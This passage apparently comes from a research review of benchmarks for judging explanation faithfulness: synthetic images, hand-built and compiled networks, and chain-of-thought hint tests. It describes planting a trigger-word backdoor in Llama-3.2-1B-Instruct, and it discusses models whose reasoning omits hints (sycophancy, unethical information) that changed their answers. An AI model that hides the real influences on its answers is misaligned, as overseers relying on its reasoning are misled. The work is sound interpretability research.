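Suppressors can also appear in benchmarks whose designers did not plan for them. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) placed filled and empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes have the same distribution of backgrounds, and the reference marks only the shape. The networks reached about 99% accuracy on new backgrounds, so the researchers assume that the networks rely on the marked pixels, and they call any importance assigned to the background "definitely an error".

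Their design rules out a network that recognises a class by its usual background. But the shapes have random colours, so a network may find an outline by comparing the pixels on either side of it. Like x₂, the background pixels beside the shape carry no information about the class on their own, but the network may still need them. It may also need only part of the shape. If the reference marks 100 pixels equally and the network uses only 20 of them, a perfectly faithful map has a cosine similarity of 0.45 with the reference, out of a maximum of 1.

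### Taking parts off a synthetic bird

Some benchmarks keep the synthetic data but obtain the reference from the trained model. The best known is FunnyBirds, which Hesse and colleagues introduced in 2023. It contains artificial pictures of birds with beaks, eyes, feet, tails and wings in many variants, and a particular combination of parts defines each of the 50 classes. Because a computer generates the pictures, testers can remove a part and show the background that was behind it. The reference for part j is

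g_j = f(x) − f(x without part j)

If the network's score for the correct class drops from 0.9 to 0.3 when the beak is removed, the beak's reference value is 0.6. The training data includes birds with missing parts, so the altered pictures resemble ones the network was trained on. This value is a model reference, so model error does not affect the result.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the method to three other kinds of data. For binary images, they turned the birds into white silhouettes on black, leaving 47 distinguishable classes. For time series, they traced each silhouette's outline and recorded its distance from a central point, which gives up to 1,251 values. When they remove a wing, they remove it from the image and trace the outline again. For tables, they trained a network on three features between 0 and 1, with label 1 whenever

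0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6

A number in a table can't be removed the way a wing can, so the reference is the change in the model's output when a feature's value falls by one step of 0.01.

The networks' F1 scores were 0.89 on images, 0.63 on time series and 0.98 on tables. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues argue that these differences in accuracy don't matter, because the reference describes whatever the network does. Their argument holds for model error.

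They tested nine explainers. Those not yet described here are DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activity on the input with its activity on a baseline input; LORE, which derives rules from artificial neighbours of the input; and two versions of T-SHAP, an adaptation of SHAP to time series. The table gives the similarity between explanation and reference, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Explainer | Binary images | Time series | Tables |
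|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.343 | **0.522** | – |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | **0.980** |
| DeepLIFT | **0.380** | – | 0.636 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| Integrated gradients | **0.380** | – | 0.642 |
| T-SHAP, regions of interest | – | 0.386 | – |
| T-SHAP, windows | – | 0.424 | – |
| LORE | – | – | 0.784 |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that current explainers have significant limitations and that none is best for every kind of data. But some of the differences come from the scoring.

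On images, LIME has the lowest similarity but the highest score, 0.932, on a second metric, which compares an explainer's values for relevant pixels with its values for randomly chosen ones. The plain gradient scores exactly 0.5, which is chance level. The researchers attribute LIME's high score to the way it and KernelSHAP divide the image into segments that separate the bird from the background. The silhouettes probably also help, because both explainers remove a segment by setting it to black. The background is already black, so removing it changes nothing, whatever the network has learned. Both explainers can therefore score well on the second metric by finding the bird, even if they cannot identify which of its parts matter.

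On tables, the gradient's near-perfect score follows almost directly from the definition of the reference. For a step as small as 0.01,

f(x) − f(x with x_j lowered by 0.01) ≈ 0.01 × the slope of f in x_j

so the reference is nearly the gradient multiplied by a constant. DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and KernelSHAP, by contrast, measure how much each feature contributes relative to a baseline of zero. At the input (1, 0.5, 0.5), the terms of the labelling formula are 0.50, 0.18 and 0.09, so x₁ contributes most. But the sine curve is flat at x₁ = 1, and lowering the features by one step reduces the terms by only 0.0001, 0.0028 and 0.0014. A network that has learned the formula would get a reference that ranks x₁ last. Integrated gradients could be exactly right about the contributions and still score badly.

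### When another part can do the same job

The same concern applies to FunnyBirds, whose reference is calculated by removing one part at a time and measuring the change in the model's output. An explainer that does the same calculation would match the reference perfectly. Explainers that remove several parts together are scored against a quantity they were not designed to compute.

The difference is largest when parts are redundant. Suppose the network's score is 0.6 if the beak or the wings are visible, plus 0.3 if the tail is visible. Removing only the beak or only the wings doesn't change the score, because the other is still visible. The reference therefore gives all the credit to the tail, although the tail alone would produce a score of only 0.3, and the beak or the wings alone would produce 0.6. The Shapley values are 0.3 for each part, and their similarity with the reference is only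 1/3. Faber and colleagues used a case like this, with two interchangeable motifs, to argue for synthetic references over removal tests on real graphs, but a synthetic reference computed by removing one part at a time has the same flaw.

The parts in FunnyBirds are likely to be redundant, since the 50 classes are a small selection from many possible combinations and a few parts may be enough to identify a bird. Training on incomplete birds probably adds to this redundancy, because a network that has to recognise birds without beaks learns to use the remaining parts. The training that makes the altered pictures familiar therefore also makes removing a single part less informative.

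Testers could instead remove the parts in every combination. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues count the body as a sixth part, so each picture would have 64 versions, which is few enough to compute exact Shapley values for the parts. The beak and the wings in the example would then get their share of the credit, but the benchmark would favour SHAP, just as it now favours explainers that remove one part at a time.

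## What is gained when the model's own mechanism is known?

FunnyBirds takes its reference from the trained network, but computes it in a way that favours some explainers. Researchers can often work out the reference from a model's mechanism if the model is simple enough to read or they built the mechanism themselves. Model error then no longer affects the comparison, but researchers still have to choose a rule for assigning credit.

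### Weights or contributions

For logistic regression, the OpenXAI benchmark uses the weights as the reference, while Akhavan Rahnama, as noted earlier, prefers each weight multiplied by the feature's value. The sum of these products is the log-odds, which a fixed formula turns into a probability. Suppose the weights are (2, −1) and the input is (0.5, 3):

log-odds = 2 · 0.5 − 1 · 3 = 1 − 3 = −2

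The probability is about 0.12. In absolute value, the first feature has the larger weight, but the second has the larger contribution (−3, against 1 for the first). Both references are exact. The weights show which feature would move the log-odds most if it rose by one unit, and the contributions show how much each feature added to this particular sum. OpenXAI uses the weights as its reference, so it would judge that an explainer returning the exact contributions had ranked the features in the wrong order.

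Weights also depend on units. If the second feature is a distance, recording it in metres rather than kilometres shrinks its weight to −0.001 but leaves its contribution at −3. Contributions depend on the baseline instead. If the baseline is an average distance of 4 km rather than zero, this contribution changes from −3 to +1.

A known model can also expose problems with other scores. Akhavan Rahnama trained a logistic regression on labels generated from 2x₀ − x₁ and set each feature to its average in turn. For most inputs, this removal test gave x₁ no importance, although the model uses it, possibly because the test measured probabilities. If a feature contributes 3 to log-odds of 8, removing it lowers the probability only from 0.9997 to 0.9933.

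### When features multiply

Even complete knowledge of a model may not settle how to divide the credit. The model f = x₁ · x₂ returns 6 for the input (2, 3), and each of these rules gives a defensible answer:

| Rule | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set each feature to 0 on its own | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Start from (0, 0) and reveal x₁ first | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Start from (0, 0) and reveal x₂ first | 6 | 0 | 6 |
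| Shapley values, starting from (0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Shapley values, starting from (1, 1) | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The formula gives no reason to prefer one row over another. The Shapley rule gives a unique answer once someone has chosen the starting point, but only because it requires every order of revealing the features to count equally, a requirement that isn't part of the model.

*A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2021) avoids this choice by using a less demanding test. Its test models are sums of terms, each of which may combine a few features. If a term combines x₁ and x₂, the paper's MatchEffects algorithm adds the explainer's credit for the two features and compares the total with the term's value. For the product above, (3, 3) and (6, 0) both pass, but so does (100, −94), because each pair sums to 6.

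If all the features interact, as they do in most deep networks, the test only checks whether the explanation sums to the output. Carmichael and Scheirer therefore report a second number, which measures how much the explainer's groups of features overlap with the model's. This number would be 0.1 if the explainer scored ten features separately but the model combined all ten in a single term.

### How explainers did on additive models

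Carmichael and Scheirer tested the explainers LIME, SHAP, PDP, MAPLE and SHAPR. PDP averages the model's output over the dataset while holding one feature at the input's value. MAPLE uses decision trees to find similar cases and fits a linear model to them. SHAPR is a version of SHAP that accounts for correlations between features.

The experiment began with 2,000 random formulas, of which 16 were discarded because they gave invalid numbers. All the explainers became less accurate as the formulas gained features and interactions, and SHAP was the most accurate overall. But the explainers did not all complete the same tests. SHAP returned explanations for 91% of the models, PDP for 82%, MAPLE for 80%, SHAPR for 40% and LIME for 39%. LIME seemed to improve as the number of features grew because, among the larger models, it explained only the simpler ones.

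Whether LIME or MAPLE scored better also depended on the distance measure. Cosine distance compares only the directions of two explanations, while Euclidean distance is also sensitive to their size. Suppose the reference is (1, −3). The explanation (0.3, −0.9) has exactly the right direction, so its cosine distance is 0, but its Euclidean distance is 2.21. The explanation (1.8, −2.6) has a cosine distance of 0.04 and a Euclidean distance of 0.89. The first explanation is better for learning the features' relative importance, but the second is better for anyone who needs the actual amounts.

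The researchers then trained additive models on real data, using both GAMs, which sum smooth curves, and networks that sum the outputs of smaller networks. The table gives the average cosine distance between the explanations and the reference, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 means the two are at right angles.

| Data and model | PDP | LIME | MAPLE | SHAP | SHAPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices, GAM | 0.340 | 0.709 | 0.652 | **0.001** | 0.111 |
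| Boston house prices, network | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0.431 | **0.001** | 0.209 |
| COMPAS, GAM | 0.821 | 0.781 | 0.863 | **0.000** | – |
| COMPAS, network | 0.328 | 0.062 | 0.274 | **0.001** | – |
| Home loans, GAM | 0.795 | 0.949 | 0.962 | **0.003** | – |
| Home loans, network | 0.761 | 0.193 | 0.270 | **0.001** | – |
| Handwritten digits, network | 0.660 | 0.253 | 0.318 | **0.049** | 0.175 |

SHAP's near-perfect results follow from the design of the test. In an additive model, the interventional Shapley values for the features in a term sum to the term minus its average. Carmichael and Scheirer add the average back before comparing, so an exact calculation would always match the reference. The results show that SHAP's sampling worked well on these models, but not that its way of splitting credit within an interaction is right.

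SHAPR estimates Chen and colleagues' observational version instead, so some of its distance from the reference on the housing data may come from the different definition. But SHAPR also did much worse than SHAP on the random formulas, where the features were independent and both versions therefore have the same target, so the gap there is explainer error.

LIME's results are partly due to how the testers converted its output. They multiplied each slope by the feature's value, which gives the right contribution for a straight line but not for a curve. For example, the term x² contributes 1 at x = 1, but its slope there is 2, so the product is 2.

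The housing network used a variable based on the proportion of Black residents in a town, so a failure to explain that variable's effect would matter in an audit. SHAP recovered the effect with an error of 0.13, relative to the spread of the true contributions, while LIME's error was 3.04 and MAPLE did not detect the effect. Checking whether an explanation sums to the model's output would not reliably catch such failures, since contributions of (−3, 1) and (1, −3) have the same sum. For the home-loan GAM, the rank correlation between the explainers' accuracy in predicting the output and their faithfulness was only 0.2.

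In a shorter version of the study, *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (2023), Carmichael and Scheirer argue that nobody should expect an explainer that does badly on these models to do well on black boxes. Like Akhavan Rahnama, they accept that an explainer that does well on these models may still do badly on black boxes. Their argument is reasonable as a default, but an explainer's weakness can be worse on a simple model than on an ordinary trained one.

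### Networks built by hand

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) borrow the idea of unit tests from software engineering, where each test checks one small piece of behaviour. For most of their tests on tabular data, they set a small network's weights by hand so that it has one known behaviour, and pair it with synthetic data that it predicts perfectly.

In the conflict test, one feature can cancel another, as when a recent dose of a fever-reducing drug makes a normal temperature uninformative. In the interaction test, an on-off feature determines how much weight another feature gets. In the "meaningful zero" test, a value of 0 changes the output, as a heart rate of 0 should. The table gives the mean squared error for the hand-built networks. These errors are comparable only within a column.

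| Explainer | Weighted sum | Conflict | Interaction | Meaningful zero | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gradient × input | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 11.899 | 0.094 | 3.287 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.000 | 0.355 | 0.352 |
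| LIME | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.000 | 0.064 | 0.064 |

Some errors in the interaction column can come from the order in which the benchmark removes inputs, rather than from a fault in the explainer. Suppose x = 2 and its weight is 3 when the switch c is on and 1 when it is off. With c on, the output is 6. The benchmark removes x first, which lowers the output to 0, so it assigns 6 to x and 0 to c. If it removed c first, it would assign 4 to c and 2 to x. Shapley values average the two orders, assigning 4 to x and 2 to c, and the benchmark counts this as an error.

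In the conflict test, the benchmark reverses the order and removes the on-off feature first. If x adds 4 and c cancels it, the reference is 4 for x and −4 for c, while the Shapley values are 2 and −2. The three gradient-based explainers do worse. The cancellation pushes the slopes inside the network to zero, so they give neither feature any credit. This is a weakness because a reader would never learn about the conflict. It was less severe in ordinary trained networks, where the error for integrated gradients fell from 0.175 to 0.060. Lee and colleagues suspect that training spreads the conflict over many neurons, so fewer of the slopes drop to zero.

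The "meaningful zero" test does not quite match its description. Lee and colleagues write that an explainer should ideally give a meaningful zero some credit, but their reference for a feature's credit is the change in output when that feature is set to 0. A feature that is already 0 therefore gets no credit, so an explainer that ignores a heart rate of 0 can pass.

Other results do reveal explainer error. Shapley sampling and KernelSHAP estimate the same values, so at least one of them must be wrong where they differ widely. In another test, some features add the same amount to the score of every class, so they don't change the probabilities and should get no credit. DeepLIFT had an average error of 62.9 on this test. Lee and colleagues found that Captum, a popular software library, applied a normalisation step in the wrong place, and the error fell to zero when they corrected it. On an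 ordinary trained network, nobody could have been sure that those features had no effect on the probabilities.

### Transformers that run a known program

Researchers often want to find a circuit in a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. A circuit is a small part of the network responsible for one behaviour. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) made the search for circuits testable with a compiler that turns a readable program into a transformer's weights.

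One program compiled with Tracr calculates what fraction of the symbols so far are "x". For the input "xacx", it first marks each x, giving 1, 0, 0, 1, and then averages the marks up to each position, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr turns the marking step into a feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately, and the averaging step into an attention head, which combines information from several positions. Each variable gets its own dimensions in the network's working memory, so researchers know where every intermediate result is stored.

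Such networks differ from trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes them as containing only the components that the program needs, which leaves a circuit-finding method little to reject. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a model to recover programs from the weights. It recovered over 30% of them exactly, and over 70% of the programs it produced behaved the same as the originals. They say the simple form of Tracr's weights made this possible.

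Making the networks more natural can invalidate the known answer. Lindner and colleagues compiled a sorting program into a network, then used training to compress it into fewer dimensions. The smaller network still sorted almost perfectly, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original. The original network had a separate dimension for each possible target position, while the compressed one seemed to store the position as a single number. An explainer that correctly reported this would have scored worse when judged against the original program.

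Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (*InterpBench*, 2024) therefore train a new network to reproduce the program's steps as well as its answers. During training, they run the network on one input but replace the activity of one component with its activity on another input. Suppose the input is "aa" and the replacement for the marking step comes from "xx". With this swap, the program would output a fraction of 1, so the network has to do the same, even though its input contains no x. They also swap the activity of components outside the circuit and penalise the network if its output changes.

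Without the second requirement, networks still responded correctly to swaps inside the circuit, but components outside it also affected the output. With the requirement, swapping those outside components had little effect. Some doubt remains because setting them to zero did change the output. The training allows an outside component to add a constant amount, which is still there after a swap but disappears when the component is set to zero. Gupta and colleagues accept that their circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider setting components to zero an unreliable test.

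### How well did methods find the circuits?

Gupta and colleagues compared several circuit-finding methods on 16 of these networks. ACDC removes connections one at a time and keeps those that affect the output. Edge attribution patching estimates the same effects from gradients, and a variant averages the gradients along a path, as the integrated gradients method does. Subnetwork probing trains a mask that switches off as much of the network as possible.

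ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing of whole components (p ≈ 0.0004). Earlier tests on a few tasks, including some with circuits that people had found by hand, had not been able to show this. The difference between ACDC and the path-averaging variant was not statistically significant. Plain attribution patching did poorly, perhaps partly because the benchmark's networks had unusually small gradients. The gradients may have been small because Gupta and colleagues trained the networks until they passed every swap test on the validation data. A method that relies on gradients could do better on an ordinary network.

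Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, tested two newer methods on 16 networks, 15 of them from InterpBench. One method trains a graph neural network on other networks whose circuits are known, and the other trains a separate explainer for each network. They scored each method by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen connection from the circuit above a randomly chosen one from outside it. The median scores were 0.946 and 0.950.

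A score of 0.946 is less precise than it sounds when the circuit is small. The largest network in the test had 1,520 connections. If 20 of them belonged to the circuit, that score would mean that an average of 81 wrong connections ranked above each right one.

The graph neural network may also have learned to recognise an effect of how the benchmark's networks were trained. InterpBench's training discourages components outside the circuit from responding to changes in the input, and the method sees each component's activity on two different inputs. When Tan and colleagues stopped connections from exchanging information, so that the method scored each one only from its own data, the median was still 0.926. In a naturally trained network, the components inside and outside the circuit might not differ so clearly.

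Their work also shows that good test networks are hard to produce. They trained networks for 30 more programs, and 21 of these networks failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs. Of InterpBench's 84 networks based on such programs, they dropped 48 because each had the same circuit as one of eight others, and one because it was defective. Any average over the full benchmark therefore counts a few circuits many times.

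Finding a circuit doesn't explain what its parts do. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents the circuits of all 84 networks and asked them to run experiments and assign each of the 163 components one of five roles. The best agent was right 79% of the time, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common role. A different model did best at describing the whole task, scoring 83%. In Llama-3-8B, a naturally trained model, an agent correctly explained 8 of the 10 components in an addition circuit, but the answer key there was other researchers' analysis rather than a program.

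Most trained models have no known circuit, so researchers use removal tests instead. The benchmark *MIB* (2025) measures how well circuits of different sizes preserve the model's behaviour, and reports that attribution and mask-training methods do best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition based on MIB, reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well.

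A method's success on one kind of benchmark may not carry over to the other. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) mentions concerns that results from synthetic transformers may not apply to trained ones, and cites evidence that two circuits can overlap heavily without both being faithful. In the program that counts x's, a circuit that omits only the connection between the marking and averaging steps can't perform the calculation. A stricter test checks whether the circuit also reproduces the model's mistakes.

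Gupta and colleagues argue that their small networks set a minimum standard because methods that fail on them will not give faithful results on large language models. Lindner and colleagues also call compiled models a minimum bar. The problem with small gradients suggests some caution in interpreting even these failures, since a method can fail because of how the test networks were made.

### Planting a habit in an ordinary model

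Instead of building the whole mechanism, researchers can train an ordinary model to have one known habit. Sippy, Bansal and Weld (2020), in *Data Staining*, did this with classifiers that label reviews as positive or negative:

1. Choose two words at random.
2. In the training data, give every review that contains both words the label that is less common among such reviews.
3. Train a classifier on the altered data.
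4. Check that it follows the new rule in at least 90% of the relevant test reviews.
5. Explain its predictions for test reviews whose labels the rule changes, and count how many of the two words are among the top-ranked ones.

The classifiers followed the rule 95% of the time on average. On most of the black-box models, LIME and SHAP did worse than a simple "greedy" explainer, which ranks words by how much removing them changes the output. On decision trees, however, the greedy explainer did worst.

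The form of the rule probably helped the greedy explainer. The rule needs both words, so removing either one stops the rule from applying, and both get a high score. If either word had been enough, removing one from a review that contained both would have changed nothing. Sippy and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of rule may suit the greedy explainer.

They also point out that if a chosen word always appears with a second word, the classifier may follow the rule by relying on the second one. The test would then penalise an explainer for correctly naming that second word. They could inspect logistic regressions and decision trees directly, and the chosen words were always among the most important features. For the other models, they could only compare predictions.

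The proposed remedy is to repeat the test with different words. If two explainers each pick one of two identical features at random, there is a 25% chance that only the first explainer loses points in a given run, and about a 0.1% chance that this happens in all five runs. But the first explainer can fall behind without losing every run, and in this example it has a 38% chance of having the lower total after five runs. More repetitions bring the average scores closer together, but they don't help if one explainer consistently prefers, say, the more common of two words.

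Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to answer with a single Chinese character whenever the prompt contained the trigger word "Bumfuzzle". The training data included the same prompts without the trigger word, paired with the original model's answers, so no other word in the prompts could predict the response. They trained a second version more aggressively, which damaged its other abilities. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems was 8%, compared with about 50% for the first version. Both versions gave the Chinese character every time the trigger word appeared. The table shows the share of credit each explainer assigned to the trigger word, where higher is better.

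| Explainer | First version | Aggressively trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one token at a time | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

The explainers rank in the same order for both models, but score far lower on the first. Removing one token at a time involves no sampling, so that method's score of 0.078 most likely means that removing tokens other than the trigger changed the first model's output. The trigger was enough to produce the response, but it was apparently not the only influence on how strongly the model favoured that response. Treating the trigger as the whole reference penalises explainers for reporting the other influences.

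A perfect response rate is therefore not enough to verify a planted habit. Testers should also remove the trigger and check that the response disappears, then keep the trigger, change the rest of the prompt, and check that the probability of the response stays the same. Replacing "Bumfuzzle" with other rare words would show whether the model responds to this word in particular or to any word that looks out of place. Even these tests compare only inputs and outputs, so they can't show whether the model has more than one internal route from the trigger to the response. To find that out, testers would have to intervene on the model's internal components, as Gupta and colleagues do.

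## Do the same confusions arise when the explanation is written text?

When testers plant a habit in a model, they know one cause of its output and can check whether an explainer finds it. Researchers test language models' written explanations in the same way. They add something to the prompt that changes the model's answer, then check whether the model's explanation mentions it.

A language model can state its reasons after answering or write out its reasoning before answering, in what researchers call a chain of thought. A separate model can also translate the language model's activations into a description, such as "a biography that is about to give someone's real name".

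A program can compare a heat map with a reference directly, but a keyword search or another language model, called a judge, usually has to interpret a text before it can be scored. Mistakes in this step add scoring error. Suppose half of a model's chains of thought mention a certain influence. A judge that recognises 90% of the mentions, and wrongly finds a mention in 20% of the other texts, measures a rate of 55% (0.9 × 50 + 0.2 × 50). If another model has the same true rate but writes longer texts, and the judge wrongly finds a mention in 40% of those without one, the measured rate is 65%. Automated scores for sparse autoencoders similarly depend on a language model's reading.

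### The hint test

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, following a design by Yanda Chen and colleagues. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with several kinds of hint, each pointing to a wrong answer. A sycophancy hint might say that a professor favours the answer. A consistency hint tells the model that it gave this answer earlier, and a metadata hint places the answer in data attached to the question. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the tester treats the hint as the cause and checks whether the chain of thought acknowledges it. The faithfulness rate is the share of these switches in which it does.

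This test needs no annotated reasons and depends little on the correct answers. Young notes that about 6.7% of the recorded answers in MMLU, the source of 300 of the questions, are wrong, and argues that this affects accuracy but not faithfulness. That is nearly right, but the recorded answers determine which options count as wrong, so a hint meant to point to a wrong option can point to the correct one. The hint may then lead the model to check that option and find a sound argument for it, and the test would count the explanation as unfaithful if the text did not mention the hint.

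A switch to the hinted answer can also be a coincidence. Adding any text to the prompt changes some answers, and with four options, about a third of random switches would be to the hinted one. A chain of thought that left out the hint would then be accurate, but the test would mark it unfaithful.

### Three readings of the same texts

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases in which a model had switched to the hinted answer:

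- A keyword search with 38 patterns, such as "the professor suggested", gave a faithfulness rate of 74.4%.
- A pipeline that ran the same search, and passed texts without a match to a panel of three language models, gave 82.6%.
- Claude Sonnet 4, used to judge whether the hint served as a reason for the answer and was not just mentioned in passing, gave 69.7%.

The table compares the pipeline with Sonnet. The last two columns count the cases in which only one of them found an acknowledgement.

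| Hint | Cases | Pipeline | Sonnet | Pipeline only | Sonnet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 883 | 2 |
| Consistency | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 267 | 52 |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 151 | 297 |
| Information about the grader | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 313 | 230 |
| Unethical information | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 432 | 141 |
| All | 10,276 | 82.6% | 69.7% | 2,046 | 722 |

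The table omits the keyword search because Young's figures for each type of hint average about 82%, which does not match the overall figure of 74.4%.

The abstract of *Lie to Me* says that models acknowledge sycophancy hints 53.9% of the time, which is Sonnet's figure. A reader who saw only the pipeline's figure of 97.3% would conclude that the models almost always acknowledge such hints. The models' ranking also changes, with Qwen3.5-27B falling from first of 12 under the pipeline to seventh under Sonnet, and OLMo-3.1-32B rising from ninth to third.

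The result also depends on which text the classifier reads. In *Lie to Me*, a keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers.

### Different definitions or plain mistakes?

Suppose a model writes that the professor suggested B, then analyses the chemistry and says that its own analysis also leads to B. The keyword search classifies this text as faithful because it mentions the professor. Sonnet classifies it as unfaithful because the text presents the analysis, not the professor's view, as the reason for the answer. Both classifications are correct under their own definitions. The mention may be enough for someone who monitors a model for outside influence, but not for someone who wants to know why the model chose B, because the model chose a different answer before it saw the hint.

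Young attributes the gap between the classifiers to such differences in definition, not to measurement error. We can partly check this with the table. A text can't present the hint as a reason without referring to it, so if Sonnet's definition were merely stricter, the pipeline would also find an acknowledgement wherever Sonnet did. The last column would then contain only zeros.

For the sycophancy hints, 883 of the 885 disagreements go in the direction this account predicts. For the metadata hints, 297 of the 448 go the other way. In one of these, a model wrote that D best fitted the "expected format". Sonnet classified this as a reference to the metadata, but the keyword search found nothing. Either Sonnet was wrong or the pipeline missed a real reference. Across all hints, 722 disagreements go in this direction, so a stricter definition can't explain all of them.

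Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating judge error in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues …* because they gave two judges the same written criteria. They tested 15 models on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. A cue revealed the user's political leaning or another preference, either in the user's message or in a document that a tool returned. The judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6-Luna, decided whether the chain of thought stated a decision to tailor the answer to the preference. Merely mentioning the preference did not count.

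The judges' agreement was 0.751, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. GPT-5.6-Luna found stated decisions more often than the other judge did for every model, and the judges' rankings of the models had a correlation of 0.846. The main findings held with both judges, including that models state the decision less often when the preference comes from a tool than from the user.

An error that depends on the condition would bias a comparison like this one, though an error that affects both conditions equally may not. If models state such decisions less directly when the preference comes from a tool, both judges may miss more of them, and part of the difference between conditions would come from the judges' errors.

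Human labels would help, but Young's study has none. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven ways of detecting unfaithful reasoning, including language-model judges, against expert labels. The experts annotated over 1,000 chains of thought from four language models and marked the steps that supported their verdicts. With these labels, researchers can identify a judge that misreads a text. But the experts also saw only the text, so a judge that agrees with them perfectly may share their mistakes about what the model computed. Jacovi and Goldberg object to using human judgement as a test of faithfulness for this reason.

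### Is an omission unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test mistakes incompleteness for unfaithfulness. A language model's answer results from a very large number of simultaneous operations, and a short text has to leave most of them out. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test were faithful according to other metrics. They also report that models mention the hint much more often when given a larger budget for reasoning.

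"Incomplete" fairly describes a text that gives three real reasons and omits a fourth. The description is less convincing when the omitted factor changed the answer, because a reader would wrongly expect the model to give the same answer without it. The support from other metrics is also only as reliable as those metrics, many of which were close to chance in an earlier study by the same two researchers.

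In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, argues that most safety analyses may not require a chain of thought to record every step behind an answer. It suggests treating the text as a scratchpad that a model uses for tasks too long to complete without writing. On this view, the important question is whether the model needs the text for a given task. A model that has to plan twenty steps may need to write them down, even if it can switch to a professor's answer without mentioning it.

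### Faithfulness or self-consistency

Tamera Lanham and colleagues introduced four tests in 2023 that need no judge to interpret the reasoning. A tester alters the chain of thought and observes the answer:

- **Early answering:** cut the text off before the end.
- **Adding mistakes:** insert an error and let the model continue from there.
- **Filler tokens:** replace the text with dots.
- **Paraphrasing:** reword the beginning and let the model continue.

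In the first three, a changed answer counts as evidence of faithfulness. In the paraphrasing test, an unchanged answer does.

Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank argue that tests like these measure self-consistency instead. According to *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Parcalabescu and Frank found that different tests often produced different results for the same chain of thought. They concluded that the tests compare a model's outputs with each other, not an explanation with the computation behind it.

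Suppose a model works out a sum before it writes anything, then accurately describes how it did so. Replacing the description with dots doesn't change the answer, so the filler-token test counts an accurate explanation as unfaithful. Now suppose a hint leads a model to write an argument for B, and the model then answers whatever the argument supports. Damaging the argument changes the answer, so the argument counts as faithful, although it never mentions the hint.

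*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes between sufficient and necessary chains of thought. A chain of thought is sufficient if it contains the information needed for the answer, and necessary if the model uses it rather than answering directly from the prompt. The description of the sum is sufficient but not necessary. The argument for B is both, but it still omits what prompted it.

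Parcalabescu and Frank proposed their own measure, CC-SHAP, which they also regard as a measure of self-consistency. It uses Shapley values to estimate how much each part of the input contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then takes the cosine similarity of the two sets of contributions. Suppose the question, the options and the hint contribute 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 to the answer, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the explanation. The similarity is only 0.46, which correctly reflects the mismatch.

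But a part of the input can contribute to an explanation that never mentions it. If the hint led the model to write an argument for B, removing the hint would make almost every sentence of that argument less likely. The hint then contributes strongly to both the answer and the explanation, so CC-SHAP is high even though a reader of the explanation learns nothing about the hint.

Researchers still use self-consistency tests as tests of faithfulness. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) edits a model's explanation to support a different label, then shows it to the model in a new session with the original question. If the model switches to the new label, the explanation is marked faithful. A model that always follows the explanation in its prompt would pass every time. The paper's other metric averages three scores and marks the top quarter of each dataset as faithful, so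 its faithfulness rate is about 25% by construction.

### Testing predictions or changing the model

One reply is to test an explanation against the model's behaviour on other inputs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gives a second model, the predictor, a question, the first model's answer and a similar question. The predictor then has to say how the first model will answer the similar question:

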